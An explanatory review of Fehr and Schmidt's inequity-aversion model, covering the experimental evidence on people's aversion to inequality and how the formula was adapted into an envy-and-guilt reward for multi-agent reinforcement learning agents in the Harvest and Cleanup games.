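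Fehr and Schmidt have a stronger case against the alternative that Binmore and Shaked prefer, which explains behaviour by social norms and holds that the framing of the experiment triggers one of them. Fehr and Schmidt reply that this approach can accommodate almost any result unless it includes a theory of which norm applies when. Their own formula rules out some results, since it predicts that nobody will offer more than half in an ultimatum game and that competing proposers will offer the responder everything.

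In *Blaming the Messenger*, Eckel and Gintis (2009) defend Fehr and Schmidt against Binmore and Shaked, who had asked for more scepticism towards large claims built on slender data. They reply that economists should be sceptical when accepting a theory, and that Fehr and Schmidt had only proposed one, which other economists then tested many times. They also deny that the data are slender, and list eight kinds of game in which people reliably depart from selfishness. That list is good evidence that people care about what others get, but it does not distinguish inequity aversion from other motives. Eckel and Gintis themselves write that a refusal in the ultimatum game suggests that the responder is inequality averse, is upholding a norm, or is punishing the proposer.

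The exchange closed with a rejoinder in *Experimental Economics*, in which Binmore and Shaked observe that no fact in their critique is disputed in either reply. They treat this as a concession, though silence is weak evidence of agreement. The critics were right on Shaked's central point, because nobody showed that the 1999 weights were independent of the punishment data. Fehr and Schmidt refuted the charge that they had claimed to estimate the weights, and partly answered the charge that they changed them at will. Binmore and Shaked had already granted that the model predicts the market games and the public-goods game without punishment no worse than the assumption of selfishness does, and they accept in their rejoinder that social preferences are real.

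### What 289 estimates add up to

In *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) searched 1,916 articles citing Fehr and Schmidt and found 40 that estimated the weights α, β or both. These articles contained 289 estimates, mostly means or medians for a group of subjects. They pooled the estimates, counting the more precise ones more heavily, and found a mean α of 0.467 (95 percent credible interval 0.302 to 0.642) and a mean β of 0.331 (0.266 to 0.396).

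The pooled means of α and β are both clearly above zero, so "inequity averse" is a fair description of the average subject. A responder with an α of 0.467 would refuse any offer below about 24 percent of the money. A subject with a β of 0.331 would not share in the dictator game, because the model requires a β of 0.5 for sharing. The pooled β is very close to the mean in Fehr and Schmidt's assumed population, while the pooled α is a little over half their mean.

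Individual estimates vary widely around these means. Of the 145 estimates of α, 57 are zero or negative. A person with a negative α is pleased when somebody already ahead of her gets more, and the formula can represent her as easily as it can represent an envious person. Fitting the formula to someone's choices therefore does not show that she is inequity averse. The name applies only if both weights are positive.

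Two other assumptions from 1999 also fit the estimates poorly. Fehr and Schmidt required α to be at least as large as β, but α is larger in only 57 of the 140 cases with estimates of both. When they calculated how many groups could sustain cooperation, they also assumed that the weights were perfectly correlated, but the correlation across these cases is 0.04, which is not significantly different from zero.

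The weights also depend on the task. In games where the other player can act, such as the ultimatum game, the estimates of α have a mean of 0.63 and a median of 0.30. When one person chooses between ways of dividing money, the mean is 0.12 and the median is −0.07. The mean of β is instead higher in individual choices, at 0.31 compared with 0.11 in games. If α measured only a dislike of having less, it should not matter whether the other player can act. Nunnari and Pozzi take the difference as support for the view that α in games also reflects reciprocity, the wish to repay kindness and punish meanness.

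They also checked whether researchers had tended to publish only striking estimates, and found some warning signs but no compelling evidence. Correcting for this possible bias lowers α to 0.340 and raises β to 0.400, so both remain well above zero but β becomes larger than α.

The analysis exists in several versions. *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022), an earlier one, covered 85 estimates from 26 articles and reported a mean α of 0.426. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024), a review of the field, cites a version with 297 estimates from 41 articles, in which mean α is 0.533 and mean β is 0.326. The weighted mean of α in that version is 0.727 for strategic games and 0.266 for dictator experiments. Some dislike of being behind therefore remains when there is no opponent to punish, but it is much weaker.

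### The same people in four games

A prediction can be accurate on average and still be wrong about individuals. In 1999, Fehr and Schmidt called for experiments in which the same people play several games. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) ran one with 72 people at Royal Holloway, University of London, reported in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*. Each subject played four two-player games with £20 at stake and learned the results only at the end. The researchers could not calculate a unique value for each weight from the answers of eleven subjects, so the analysis covers the other 61.

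Blanco and colleagues measured α by the lowest ultimatum offer a person would accept. For β they used a modified dictator game with 21 choices. In each, the dictator could either keep £20 and leave the other player nothing, or give both players £x, with x running from 0 to 20. The first option has a utility of 20 − 20β and the second a utility of x, so someone who starts to prefer equality at x has a β of about 1 − x/20. On average, people switched at roughly £11, which gives a β of 0.45. Two of the 61 people preferred nothing for both players to £20 for themselves. Their β is at least 1, which Fehr and Schmidt had excluded as implausible.

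The other games included a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. If both cooperate they get £14 each, if both defect they get £10 each, and if only one defects, the defector gets £17 and the cooperator gets £7. When the first mover cooperates, the second mover's utility is 14 if she cooperates and 17 − 10β if she defects, so the model predicts that she will cooperate if her β is above 0.3. In the public-goods game, every pound contributed paid 70 pence to each of the two players. The model predicts that a person who expects her partner to contribute will also contribute if her β is above 0.3. A person's β from the dictator task therefore gives a yes-or-no prediction of her choice in each of these games.

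Blanco and colleagues found that the model had considerable predictive power for the subjects as a group but often failed for individuals. The weights they measured in the first two tasks were weak predictors of what the same person did in other tasks, though in one case the model worked for individuals and failed for the group.

Both results can be true at once. In a group of ten people, four might have a β above the threshold and four might cooperate, so the totals would match. But if a high β had nothing to do with cooperating, only one or two of the four cooperators would, on average, have a high β. The 1999 check compared only totals, so it could not have detected this mismatch between individuals.

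Each subject made few decisions in each game, which makes the measurements noisy and weakens correlations even between stable traits. Blanco and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found people fairly consistent across variants of a single game, but they conclude that the model captures different motives in different games, and that a person who has one of these motives need not have the others. If they are right, calling a responder inequity averse because she refused $3 out of $10 does little to predict how she would treat somebody poorer than herself.

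### Intentions and brain activity

Evidence about motives has to come from experiments that hold the payoffs fixed and change something else. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher ran such an experiment in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003). In each of four small ultimatum games, the proposer could offer to keep 8 and give the responder 2, and only his alternative to that offer differed. When he could have offered 5 each, 44 percent of responders refused the 8–2 split. The refusal rate was 27 percent when his alternative was to keep 2 and give 8, 18 percent when he had no alternative, and 9 percent when his alternative was to keep everything.

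According to the formula, anyone with an α above 1/3 refuses the 8–2 split in all four games. The 18 percent who refused when the proposer had no choice were probably objecting to the outcome. The rise to 44 percent when the proposer could have shared equally must come from what the offer revealed about the proposer. Blount likewise found that responders accept low offers more readily from a random device than from a person.

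Eckel and Gintis cite two more experiments in favour of punishment as the motive, but these are less decisive. In one, rejections fell when only the proposer knew how much money there was to divide. Responders could not tell how stingy the offer was or how large the gap between the shares was, so either motive could explain the fall. In the other, a refusal cost the responder her share while the proposer kept his, and responders rarely refused. Refusing would not have punished the proposer and would have widened the gap, so neither motive gave responders a reason to refuse.

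In *Neural Evidence for Inequality-Averse Social Preferences* (2010), Tricomi, Rangel, Camerer and O'Doherty looked for a brain response to inequality. They recruited people in pairs, gave one member of each pair a large sum, and scanned both while they evaluated further payments from the experimenter to themselves and to their partner. They measured activity in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, two regions involved in valuing rewards. In the better-paid subjects, these regions responded more strongly to the partner's payments than to the subject's own, and in the worse-paid subjects the pattern was reversed.

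The partner had done nothing kind or mean, so reciprocity cannot easily account for the difference. This comes closest, of the evidence here, to showing that people respond to inequality itself, including inequality in their own favour. It does not show that the same response makes a responder refuse $3, and the refusal rates in the four small games suggest that many refusals have another cause.

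### Unequal or undeserved

"Inequity" means unfairness, but the formula measures inequality. Fehr and Schmidt treated the two as the same because their subjects had done nothing to deserve more or less. The difference matters once people have earned the money. Fehr and Charness review experiments in which dictators kept more when they had earned the money themselves and gave more to recipients who had helped to produce it.

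In a 2007 experiment by Cappelen and colleagues, subjects invested money, and a random draw determined whether each investment doubled or quadrupled. Each pair then pooled their output, and one member divided it. Suppose Anna invests 100 and receives 400, while Ben invests 50 and receives 100, so the pool holds 500. A strict egalitarian would give each of them 250. Someone who rewards effort but not luck would divide the pool in proportion to the investments, giving Anna 333 and Ben 167. A libertarian would let them keep the 400 and the 100 they produced. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, applied to their earnings after the cost of investing, the preferred split is 275 for Anna and 225 for Ben.

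Cappelen and colleagues classified 43.5 percent of their subjects as strict egalitarians, 38.1 percent as people who reward investment and 18.4 percent as libertarians. A later study with Norwegian and German students found only 22.5 percent strict egalitarians and 35 percent libertarians. A libertarian who keeps more than his partner may care a great deal about fairness, but he looks selfish in a model that measures unfairness by the gap in earnings. The older phrase "inequity aversion" may describe such people accurately while the formula does not.

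### How many people are inequality averse?

The best current counts come from tasks in which one person divides money and nobody can respond. In Rudolf Kerschbamer's Equality Equivalence Test (2015), people choose repeatedly between an equal split and an unequal one that puts them sometimes ahead and sometimes behind. A person counts as inequality averse if she puts a negative value on the other's payoff when behind and a positive value on it when ahead. Altruists value the other's payoff positively, or at least never negatively, in both positions. Fehr and Charness collected the results.

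| Sample | Inequality averse | Altruistic | Envious or spiteful | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five student samples (92 to 280 people each) | 7–12% | 28–50% | 2–10% | 29–58% |
| Denmark (885 people) | 23% | 47% | 9% | 20% |
| United States (1,000 people) | 42% | 28% | 8% | 17% |
| Germany, 2016 (2,794 people) | 65% | 13% | 14% | 5% |
| Germany, 2018 (2,583 people) | 68% | 12% | 11% | 8% |

The last four rows come from broad samples of the population, and even there the share ranges from about a quarter to two thirds. The test uses only the signs of the weights, so people with a weak dislike of inequality are counted in the same column as those with a strong one.

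Other researchers used an algorithm to group people by their choices without fixing the number of types in advance. In three broad samples, it found an altruistic, an inequality-averse and a predominantly selfish group. The inequality-averse group contained 37 percent of a Danish sample, and 51 and 46 percent of two Swiss ones. Fehr and Charness call it the majority group, but although it is the largest in each sample, it is more than half of only one. Their broader conclusion, that a large majority of people have social preferences of some sort, is better supported. It appears in the version that the *Journal of Economic Literature* published in 2025.

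The name fits students less well than other people. In *The Missing Type*, Epper, Senn and Fehr (2024) compared a student sample with a representative one and found no inequality-averse group among the students, only altruists and selfish people. In an earlier experiment by Charness and Rabin, 69 percent of students chose 400 for themselves and 750 for another person over 400 each. Anyone with a positive α would have chosen the equal split, since it cost them nothing.

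Most of economists' evidence on social preferences comes from students, yet the student samples above fit poorly with the weights Fehr and Schmidt chose in 1999. They gave 70 percent of their population a positive α to match the refusals in ultimatum games. In the five student samples, the inequality-averse and the envious together make up 11 to 22 percent. The comparison is rough because the people and tasks differed, but a gap this large is hard to explain unless many of the students who refuse low offers are punishing the proposer.

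The name has better support in the general population, where the pattern appears to last. The German shares barely changed in two years. People could still have switched types without changing the shares, but Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023), in *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, found the same three types in four data sets and describe them as strikingly stable over time. Sorting people into these types predicted choices outside the original data as well as a model with separate weights for each person, and substantially better than a single set of weights for everybody. The 1999 paper lacked this kind of prediction. However, these predictions are based on types of people and do not show that a person's α in an ultimatum game carries over to other games.

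The types differ between studies. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2019), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, also found three groups that were stable over time, but none was purely selfish. Two were altruistic to different degrees, and the third, which they call "behindness averse", strongly disliked having less than others. In one set of their estimates that Nunnari and Pozzi reproduce, only 12 percent of people belong to the only group with a positive α.

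## How was the utility function turned into a reward for learning agents?

The Fehr–Schmidt formula uses the amount of money each player ends up with, which in an ultimatum game is known after two moves. Hughes and colleagues used much longer games. In Harvest, five agents move around a field for 1,000 steps and eat apples, which grow back faster where more apples remain nearby and never grow back in a stripped patch. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the field to clear waste from the water supply, which earns them nothing. In both games, an agent earns its reward one apple at a time, often when the others are getting nothing, and training requires a reward value at every step.

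Hughes and colleagues identify the main problem in adapting the formula as one of timing, because agents can receive their rewards at different steps. If the formula were applied to each step's rewards alone, two agents that took turns eating would be unequal at every step, and on any step when nobody ate, an agent that had already eaten fifty apples would count as equal to one that had eaten none. A designer could instead apply the formula to everyone's totals at step 1,000 and deliver one large penalty. With a discount factor of 0.99, however, that penalty would count for less than a twenty-thousandth of its size at the beginning of the episode, and it wouldn't show which of a thousand actions caused it.

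### A running total that fades

Their solution is to keep a running total for each player j, the smoothed reward:

eⱼ(t) = γλ · eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

Here rⱼ(t) is the player's extrinsic reward at step t, γ is the discount factor, and λ is another setting the designer picks. Each step multiplies the old total by γλ and adds the new reward. Hughes and colleagues compare this to an eligibility trace, an older reinforcement learning technique that keeps a fading record of recent situations so that a later reward can be credited to them.

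The penalties then apply to differences between smoothed rewards. With N players, agent i receives the subjective reward

uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − [αᵢ/(N − 1)] · Σ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − [βᵢ/(N − 1)] · Σ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0)

where each sum again runs over all the other players. The first term is still the plain reward of the current step. Training raises the discounted total of u, and the critic, the part of the network that forecasts reward, learns to forecast penalties along with apples.

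This differs from the original, for example, when agents A and B each eat one apple, A at step 1 and B at step 4, and γλ is 0.9.

| Step | A's reward | B's reward | A's smoothed reward | B's smoothed reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | A ahead by 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | A ahead by 0.90 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | A ahead by 0.81 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 1.00 | B ahead by 0.27 |
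| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.90 | B ahead by 0.24 |

Both agents finish with one apple, so under the 1999 formula there is no inequality and each gets a utility of 1. The learning version penalises both of them at every step. A loses 2.71β over the first three steps for being ahead. If nobody eats again, A then loses another 2.71α, before discounting, as B's lead slowly fades. B loses the same two amounts in the opposite order. Agents can therefore be penalised for inequality in a game that ends with equal earnings, only because one of them ate first.

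If γλ is 0.965, an apple eaten a hundred steps ago adds only 0.03 to the smoothed reward. An agent that ate a hundred apples early in the episode and then stopped will therefore soon look no better off than its neighbours, although its final total may be far higher than theirs.

The adaptation replaced final payoffs with totals that fade over time, and it compares them at every step instead of once. It also added learning, which the economic model lacks. Fehr and Schmidt assume that players already choose rationally, and they concede that their model can explain the stable pattern after several rounds but not how play changes from round to round. The agents start out knowing nothing about the game, and the penalties affect both what they learn during training and the behaviour they settle into.

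The smoothed reward only counts what a player has already received. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) point out in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* that an agent that has just cleaned the river therefore looks worse off than the others, even though apples will soon grow for it. They correct for this by adding a forecast of future reward. Some of the original team had tried something similar in a follow-up, *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018), which compared players by their expected rewards in one version and by their past rewards in another. Both choices are compatible with the 1999 formula, which doesn't specify when a payoff counts.

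### Slips in the printed formulas

The published paper misprints the guilt penalty. Both smoothed rewards in that term carry the subscript j, so the formula, read literally, subtracts another player's total from itself. The first should belong to player i, as in the version above. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) print the term correctly in *Fairness over Equality*, as do Mohamed and colleagues.

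An earlier version of *Inequity aversion resolves intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) has a different formula, which multiplies each player's running total by that player's reward at the current step and compares the products. The product is zero on any step when a player eats nothing, however well that player has been doing, which brings back the timing problem that the smoothing was meant to solve. The earlier version also uses ηβ for the decay rate, although β already stands for guilt. Both versions report the same best values for α and β, so the product was probably an error in the write-up rather than a different experiment.

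In the main text, α is the weight on envy (the penalty for being behind) and β is the weight on guilt (the penalty for being ahead). The appendix's theoretical argument swaps the two symbols. The discussion below follows the main text.

### Access to other agents' rewards

An agent's training procedure needs the smoothed reward of every other player to compute the agent's penalties. Hughes and colleagues also let the agent observe all of these smoothed rewards at every step, alongside its 15-by-15 view of the field. Some of the other agents are outside that view most of the time, so without the smoothed rewards the agent would often be penalized for gaps it could not detect.

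Human subjects had to work out more of the comparison than the agents, which receive it already calculated as a few numbers. In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt discuss, everyone knew the rules that turned choices into money. A footnote explains that this is enough, because a player who knows the rules can calculate how unequal an expected outcome would be, even if nobody tells her what the others finally earned.

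Mohamed and colleagues object that an agent could not get other agents' rewards by interacting with the world. They regard a reward as a private signal of how good an experience was, and note that cars from different manufacturers would have no reason to share theirs. Their agent instead sees what the others observe and do, but not their rewards. It learns to predict its own rewards, then uses the same predictor to estimate what it would have received in the others' place. This approximates the others' actual rewards if all the agents earn rewards in the same way. If they don't, the estimate still describes how the observer would have fared.

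The objection has some force against the 2018 paper, given the paper's own reasoning. Hughes and colleagues explain in the supplement why they did not simply train every agent on the group's total reward, and mention that designers may lack access to that total, for instance because of privacy. But their own agents need the rewards of all the other players, and anyone who has those can add them up. The assumption that agents can observe each other's rewards is less of a problem if the agents are a model of people in a laboratory, who know the payoff rules.

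### What α = 5 and β = 0.05 mean

Hughes and colleagues chose the weights α = 5 and β = 0.05 through a parameter sweep, a search over possible values, which they describe in a single sentence. Wang and colleagues confirm that the weights came from a grid search, and in their own system they used simulated evolution instead.

That sentence most likely means that the envious agents had α = 5 and the guilty ones had β = 0.05, although it seems to describe one agent with a great deal of envy and almost no guilt. The experiments compare agents that have the guilt penalty with agents that have the envy penalty, and the theoretical argument also treats the two penalties separately. Hughes and colleagues do not state explicitly which agents had which weight, or whether they set the other weight to zero in each case.

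A more serious misunderstanding comes from comparing the size of β across the two models. In the 1999 model, a person with β = 0.05 is close to selfish and would keep everything in a dictator game. In the agents' reward, however, a single apple widens the gap for many steps, and the wider gap reduces the agent's reward at each step.

Hughes and colleagues do not calculate what this adds up to, but the calculation follows from their two equations. Suppose an agent is ahead of all four others and stays ahead. If it eats an apple now, its smoothed reward is higher by 1 at this step, by γλ at the next, by (γλ)² at the one after that, and so on. All four gaps widen by the same amount, so k steps from now the agent loses an extra β(γλ)^k. Training discounts a loss k steps away by γ^k, which turns it into β(γ²λ)^k. The extra penalties therefore sum to

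β · [1 + γ²λ + (γ²λ)² + …] = β/(1 − γ²λ)

The apple itself is worth 1. In the 1999 model, a person who is ahead of everyone and earns another dollar gains 1 and loses β. In the agents' reward, β/(1 − γ²λ) corresponds to this loss, so it can be called the effective β. By the same reasoning, an agent that stays behind everyone has an effective α of α/(1 − γ²λ).

Hughes and colleagues do not publish γ or λ, so any figure is an illustration. The table assumes γ = 0.99.

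| λ | Steps until a past reward counts half | Effective β when β = 0.05 | Effective α when α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no carry-over | 0.05 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 0.42 | 42 |
| 0.95 | 11 | 0.73 | 73 |
| 0.975 | 20 | 1.13 | 113 |
| 1 | 69 | 2.51 | 251 |

The same published β can mean almost no guilt or more guilt than Fehr and Schmidt thought anyone had. The follow-up by Wang and colleagues suggests that the true figure is towards the bottom of the table. Their discount factor is 0.99, and their running totals keep 0.975 of their value at each step. In their notation, 0.975 is the whole decay factor, γλ, and on that reading the effective β is 1.44. But they used a different training method, so the original settings may also have differed. With γ = 0.99, the effective β is above 1 whenever λ is above about 0.97.

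Fehr and Schmidt ruled out a β of 1 or more as implausible. With λ = 0.975, an agent with a lasting lead over all the others has an effective β above that limit. Eating an apple earns it 1 but brings penalties that exceed 1 after about fifty steps and total 1.13, so it does better not to eat. If it is ahead of only three of the other four, the penalties total 0.84 and the apple is worth eating again. A β of 0.05 means that a person is nearly free of guilt, but that is a poor description of an agent with a lasting lead over all the others.

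The appendix gives another reason to think the effective weight has to be large. Hughes and colleagues consider a large group in which defectors earn d in the short term and cooperators earn a smaller amount, c. If a fraction f of the group cooperates, guilt with weight β lowers a defector's payoff to d − β(d − c)f. They argue that cooperation then gives a higher payoff than defection over some range, and the only condition they state is that β is positive. But the defector's payoff falls below c only if βf is greater than 1, and because f cannot exceed 1, β must be greater than 1. A weight of 0.05 taken at face value is therefore too small, but an effective weight of 1.13 is enough if at least 89 percent of the group cooperates.

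The same conversion also makes envy much larger. The most envious people in the 1999 distribution have α = 4, so when they are behind everyone, they value an extra dollar at 5, with 1 for the money and 4 for the smaller gap. An agent with an effective α of 113 values an apple at 114 in the same position. Only 1 of that 114 comes from the apple itself, so nearly all of the incentive in training comes from catching up.

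Such an agent can also close a gap by firing a beam that fines another player. A successful shot takes 1 from the reward of the agent that fires it and 50 from its target's, whereas the human subjects who could punish free riders paid about 20 cents for each dollar they took away. The fine also lowers the target's smoothed reward. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.975, that smoothed reward could not exceed 29 even if the target ate an apple at every step, so one fine pushes it below zero. A target that had been eating an apple every ten steps, and continued to, would need about 80 steps to get back above zero. During that time, an agent whose own smoothed reward was positive would incur no envy penalty from comparison with the target.

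To give agents the average human weights, about 0.47 for α and 0.33 for β in the pooled estimates, a designer would have to enter roughly 0.02 and 0.015 under the same assumptions. Envy is slightly stronger than guilt in the human estimates, whereas it was a hundred times stronger in the sweep. The conversion also requires a value for λ, which the human data do not provide, because players' payoffs in the 1999 paper's games are compared only after everyone has moved. The experiments that Fehr and Schmidt discuss do not address how quickly people forget who has been doing well.

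### What the agents were for

Whether the mismatch in the weights matters depends on what the formula was for. A reviewer for the NeurIPS conference, where the paper appeared, asked Hughes and colleagues to explain the purpose of the research. The reviewer asked why designers who control every agent, as in robot soccer, wouldn't train them all on the group's reward. If designers control only some of the agents, guilt seemed to the reviewer like a bad idea, because it makes those agents easy to exploit. And if the aim is to study how such tendencies evolve, the reviewer thought the paper should report how each type of agent fares in mixed groups, since evolution would favour whichever type did best.

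Hughes and colleagues state two aims in the supplement to the published paper. The first is to understand which built-in tendencies, or inductive biases, in individual people lead to cooperation in groups. In machine learning, an inductive bias is whatever makes a learner arrive at some solutions more readily than others. The second aim is to build agents with the same tendencies, which the researchers hope will handle complicated situations involving many agents in a human-like way. They expect behavioural economics and multi-agent learning to help each other, as neuroscience and reinforcement learning have done for decades.

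They argue that training on the group's total reward would not serve the first aim, because it assumes away the question of how self-interested individuals come to cooperate. It also gives each agent credit for whatever the others do, so its reward is a poor measure of its own actions, and this problem grows with the number of agents. With guilt and envy added, each agent still has its own reward, although that reward also depends on everyone else's.

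A sweep is a sensible way to find weights for building agents, since any weights that work will do. To help explain human behaviour, though, the agents would also have to resemble people in the respect that produces the cooperation. That resemblance is not obvious, because α = 5 with λ = 0.975 amounts to a dislike of inequality more than twenty times as strong as any in the 1999 distribution. Hughes and colleagues could reply that they were testing whether this kind of motive can solve the problem at all, so its exact strength is secondary. That is a reasonable use of a model. The training results show what such a motive could do, but leave open whether the motive people actually have is strong enough to do it.

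Hughes and colleagues are also careful about emotional vocabulary, saying that the two penalties may "colloquially" be thought of as "reductionist models" of envy and guilt. Guilt ordinarily involves a belief that one has done something wrong, but the guilt penalty is only a deduction from reward that grows with the agent's lead over others.

Demir and colleagues show why the difference matters with a prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner has an earlier conviction that adds five years to his sentence whatever happens. If he defects and the other prisoner cooperates, the defector serves five years and the cooperator three. Because the cooperator serves two years less, the formula applies a guilt penalty to him, even though the defector has just exploited him. It applies the envy penalty to the defector. They propose rescaling each agent's smoothed reward by the highest and lowest values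 it has reached so far, so that the comparison shows how well each agent is doing by its own standards.

Harvest and Cleanup avoid this problem because every agent has the same abilities and earns the same reward for an apple. Fehr and Schmidt used a similar argument for treating equal earnings as fair in the laboratory. Even among identical agents, the penalty depends only on who has more and by how much. An agent that wanders into a rich patch by chance loses as much as one that gains the same lead by stripping a patch bare.

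## What did the reward term do in the experiments?

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in Cleanup and Harvest, some with the guilt penalty, some with the envy penalty, and some, as a baseline, on apples alone. Because an experimenter can add the penalty and change nothing else, a difference between the groups shows what the penalty caused. Economists can't run this experiment on people, whose α and β they can only estimate.

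### The two games

In Cleanup, the apple field gets its water from a river, where new waste appears on about half of all steps until it covers 40 percent of the water. Apples grow more slowly as the waste builds up. Each episode starts with so much waste that no apples grow, so nobody earns anything until somebody cleans. The apples then go to whoever is standing in the field. This is a public-goods dilemma, like the one in experiments where people pay into a common pot.

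Harvest is a commons dilemma, in which the temptation is to take too much. An empty spot with no apples within two cells cannot grow a new one. With one apple nearby, the chance of growth is 0.5 percent at each step, and with three or more it is 5 percent. When an agent eats the last apple in a patch, it therefore gains 1, but the group loses everything the patch would have produced in the rest of the 1,000 steps.

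Agents in both games also have the fining beam. A hit lowers the shooter's reward by 1 and the target's by 50, while a miss changes neither.

To check that the games are dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues trained agents in altered versions that forced some of them to cooperate or to defect. In Harvest, the forced cooperators could not pick apples where few were left, and in Cleanup, the forced free-riders could not clean. The researchers then used a Schelling diagram to plot what one more agent would earn by cooperating and by defecting, depending on how many of the others cooperated. They found that in both games a group does better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects, although a single agent can gain by defecting. The dilemmas are also "intertemporal", because the gain from defecting is immediate and the damage comes later.

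### Guilt helped in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

The baseline agents failed to cooperate in either game. In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents did much better, and two of the five came to clear large amounts of waste consistently. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for being ahead. An agent in the lead can shrink that lead fastest by cleaning, which makes apples grow for the others, and it soon learns this by trial and error.

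Envy did not help in Cleanup. An envious agent can fine whoever is ahead, but fining agents in the apple field does not make cleaning more attractive to them.

In Harvest the results were reversed. Five guilty agents did only slightly better than the baseline, while envy brought a much larger improvement, even when only one agent in five was envious. The envious agent fined those that picked too much, and the group ended up harvesting sustainably. Hughes and colleagues say guilt is a poor guide in this game because whether an agent is ahead depends on where the apples happen to be, which changes quickly.

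Each policing hit takes 51 points from the group's total, so it has to save 51 apples to make up for the loss. Hughes and colleagues call the result "grossly inefficient" and report that the group lost huge amounts to fines. The number of apples eaten therefore makes the group look more successful than its final score does. They compare this with laboratory experiments in which people also destroy a lot of money by punishing one another.

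The 2018 paper presents these results as learning curves. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) lists the final group scores as 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest. Its baseline agents, rewarded only for collecting apples, scored 89 and 485. Wang and colleagues report about 0 and 400 for their baseline agents, and a group in Harvest gets roughly 400 if everyone grabs apples as fast as possible. The improvement is large in both games, but its size is only approximate because the training set-ups differed.

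Another reason for caution about Harvest is that a high score is not enough to show that the agents are cooperating. Jaques and colleagues found that a group can score very highly because one agent never learned to collect apples, which left more for the other four. They excluded such runs and mention that Hughes and colleagues had done the same. That was reasonable, since an agent that has failed to learn is not showing restraint.

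### What happened when the penalty came late

Hughes and colleagues suspected that the penalties worked mainly because they came early, and they describe inequity aversion as an "early warning system". An agent that strips a patch gets its apples immediately, but the loss is spread over hundreds of later steps, which makes temporal credit assignment hard. The guilt penalty begins on the step when the agent pulls ahead, and envy gives the others a reason to fine it while it is still picking too much.

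To test this, Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties. The delayed guilt penalty no longer helped in Cleanup, and the delayed envy penalty no longer produced effective policing in Harvest. If the penalties had worked only by making unequal outcomes less rewarding over a whole episode, the delay should have mattered less, because the agents were still penalised for the same inequality. The researchers conclude that better credit assignment is an important part of how the term works.

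The experiment supports that conclusion, but a delay makes any reward harder to learn from. Agents would presumably also learn to pick apples more slowly if the reward for each apple came late. So the result shows that the penalty has to be prompt, but not whether it has to depend on inequality. It would be useful to test an equally prompt penalty that doesn't depend on the other agents' earnings, such as a deduction for eating an apple in a nearly empty patch. If that worked just as well in Harvest, inequality would only be a convenient sign that some agent is picking too much.

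### The payoff-curve argument

Hughes and colleagues also use their theoretical argument about guilt to explain why the penalties improve credit assignment. The argument covers only the short term. It assumes a large group in which a fraction f cooperates, each cooperator earns c, and each defector earns a larger amount, d. Guilt gives cooperation the higher utility when βf is greater than 1. With an effective β of 2, for example, more than half of the group must cooperate. Below that threshold defection still gives higher utility, so a group in which everyone defects will stay that way. This fits the finding that guilt works only if most of the agents have it, because a few guilty agents cannot bring enough of the group to cooperate. Hughes and colleagues add that the agents must start cooperating early in training for reasons other than guilt, which they believe happens in Cleanup and not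 in Harvest.

The argument for envy is less direct. A cooperator is behind the group's average payoff by (d − c)(1 − f), and its envy makes it worse off. But envy also motivates it to fine others, and Hughes and colleagues assume that the fines fall mostly on defectors. The two payoffs become

cooperator: c − α_C(d − c)(1 − f)

defector: d − α_D(d − c)(1 − f)

Here α_C is the cooperator's envy, and α_D is the damage from fines, which grows as the cooperators fall further behind. Despite the notation, α_D cannot be the defector's envy, because a defector is ahead of the average. Subtracting one line from the other shows that cooperating is better than defecting when (α_D − α_C)(1 − f) is greater than 1. Hughes and colleagues require only that α_D be larger than α_C, but the difference has to exceed 1 for cooperating to be better at even one value of f.

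If the difference is 5, cooperation yields more than defection until 80 percent of the group cooperates, after which defection yields more again. Envy therefore helps most when cooperators are rare, and guilt helps only when they are already common. This fits the large effect that a single envious agent had in Harvest.

Much of the argument depends on the assumption that the fines fall on defectors. Hughes and colleagues give two reasons for it: the easiest way to avoid a policing agent may be to cooperate, as in Harvest, and policing agents avoid fining one another for fear of retaliation. They also accept that policing has to emerge, which they think is possible only where agents learn to defect first. These are plausible explanations of results they already had. The curves show how the penalties could make cooperation more rewarding than defection in the short term, but the evidence that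 this happened in training comes mainly from the delay experiment.

### Giving apples away and destroying them

Hughes and colleagues also built three small games based on the dictator game. Two agents sit in separate rooms and can affect each other only by pressing a button.

| Game | Apples at the start | What the button does | Agents that pressed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictate apples | all in the left room | the left agent sends its uneaten apples to the right room | guilty |
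| Give apples | twice as many on the left | the left agent adds apples on the right and keeps its own | guilty |
| Take apples | twice as many on the left | the right agent removes the left agent's uneaten apples | envious |

An agent never gains an extra apple by pressing a button, and the baseline agents behaved accordingly. Guilty agents pressed significantly more often than the baseline in the first two games, even in Dictate apples, where pressing could only leave them with fewer apples. Envious agents pressed the button in Take apples and destroyed the other agent's supply.

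An agent loses no reward by giving in Give apples or destroying in Take apples, so the 1999 formula predicts that it will press for any penalty weight above zero. In Dictate apples, as in the dictator game, the formula predicts giving only if β is above 0.5. If these agents had the β of 0.05 from the parameter sweep, they gave because the penalty builds up over many steps.

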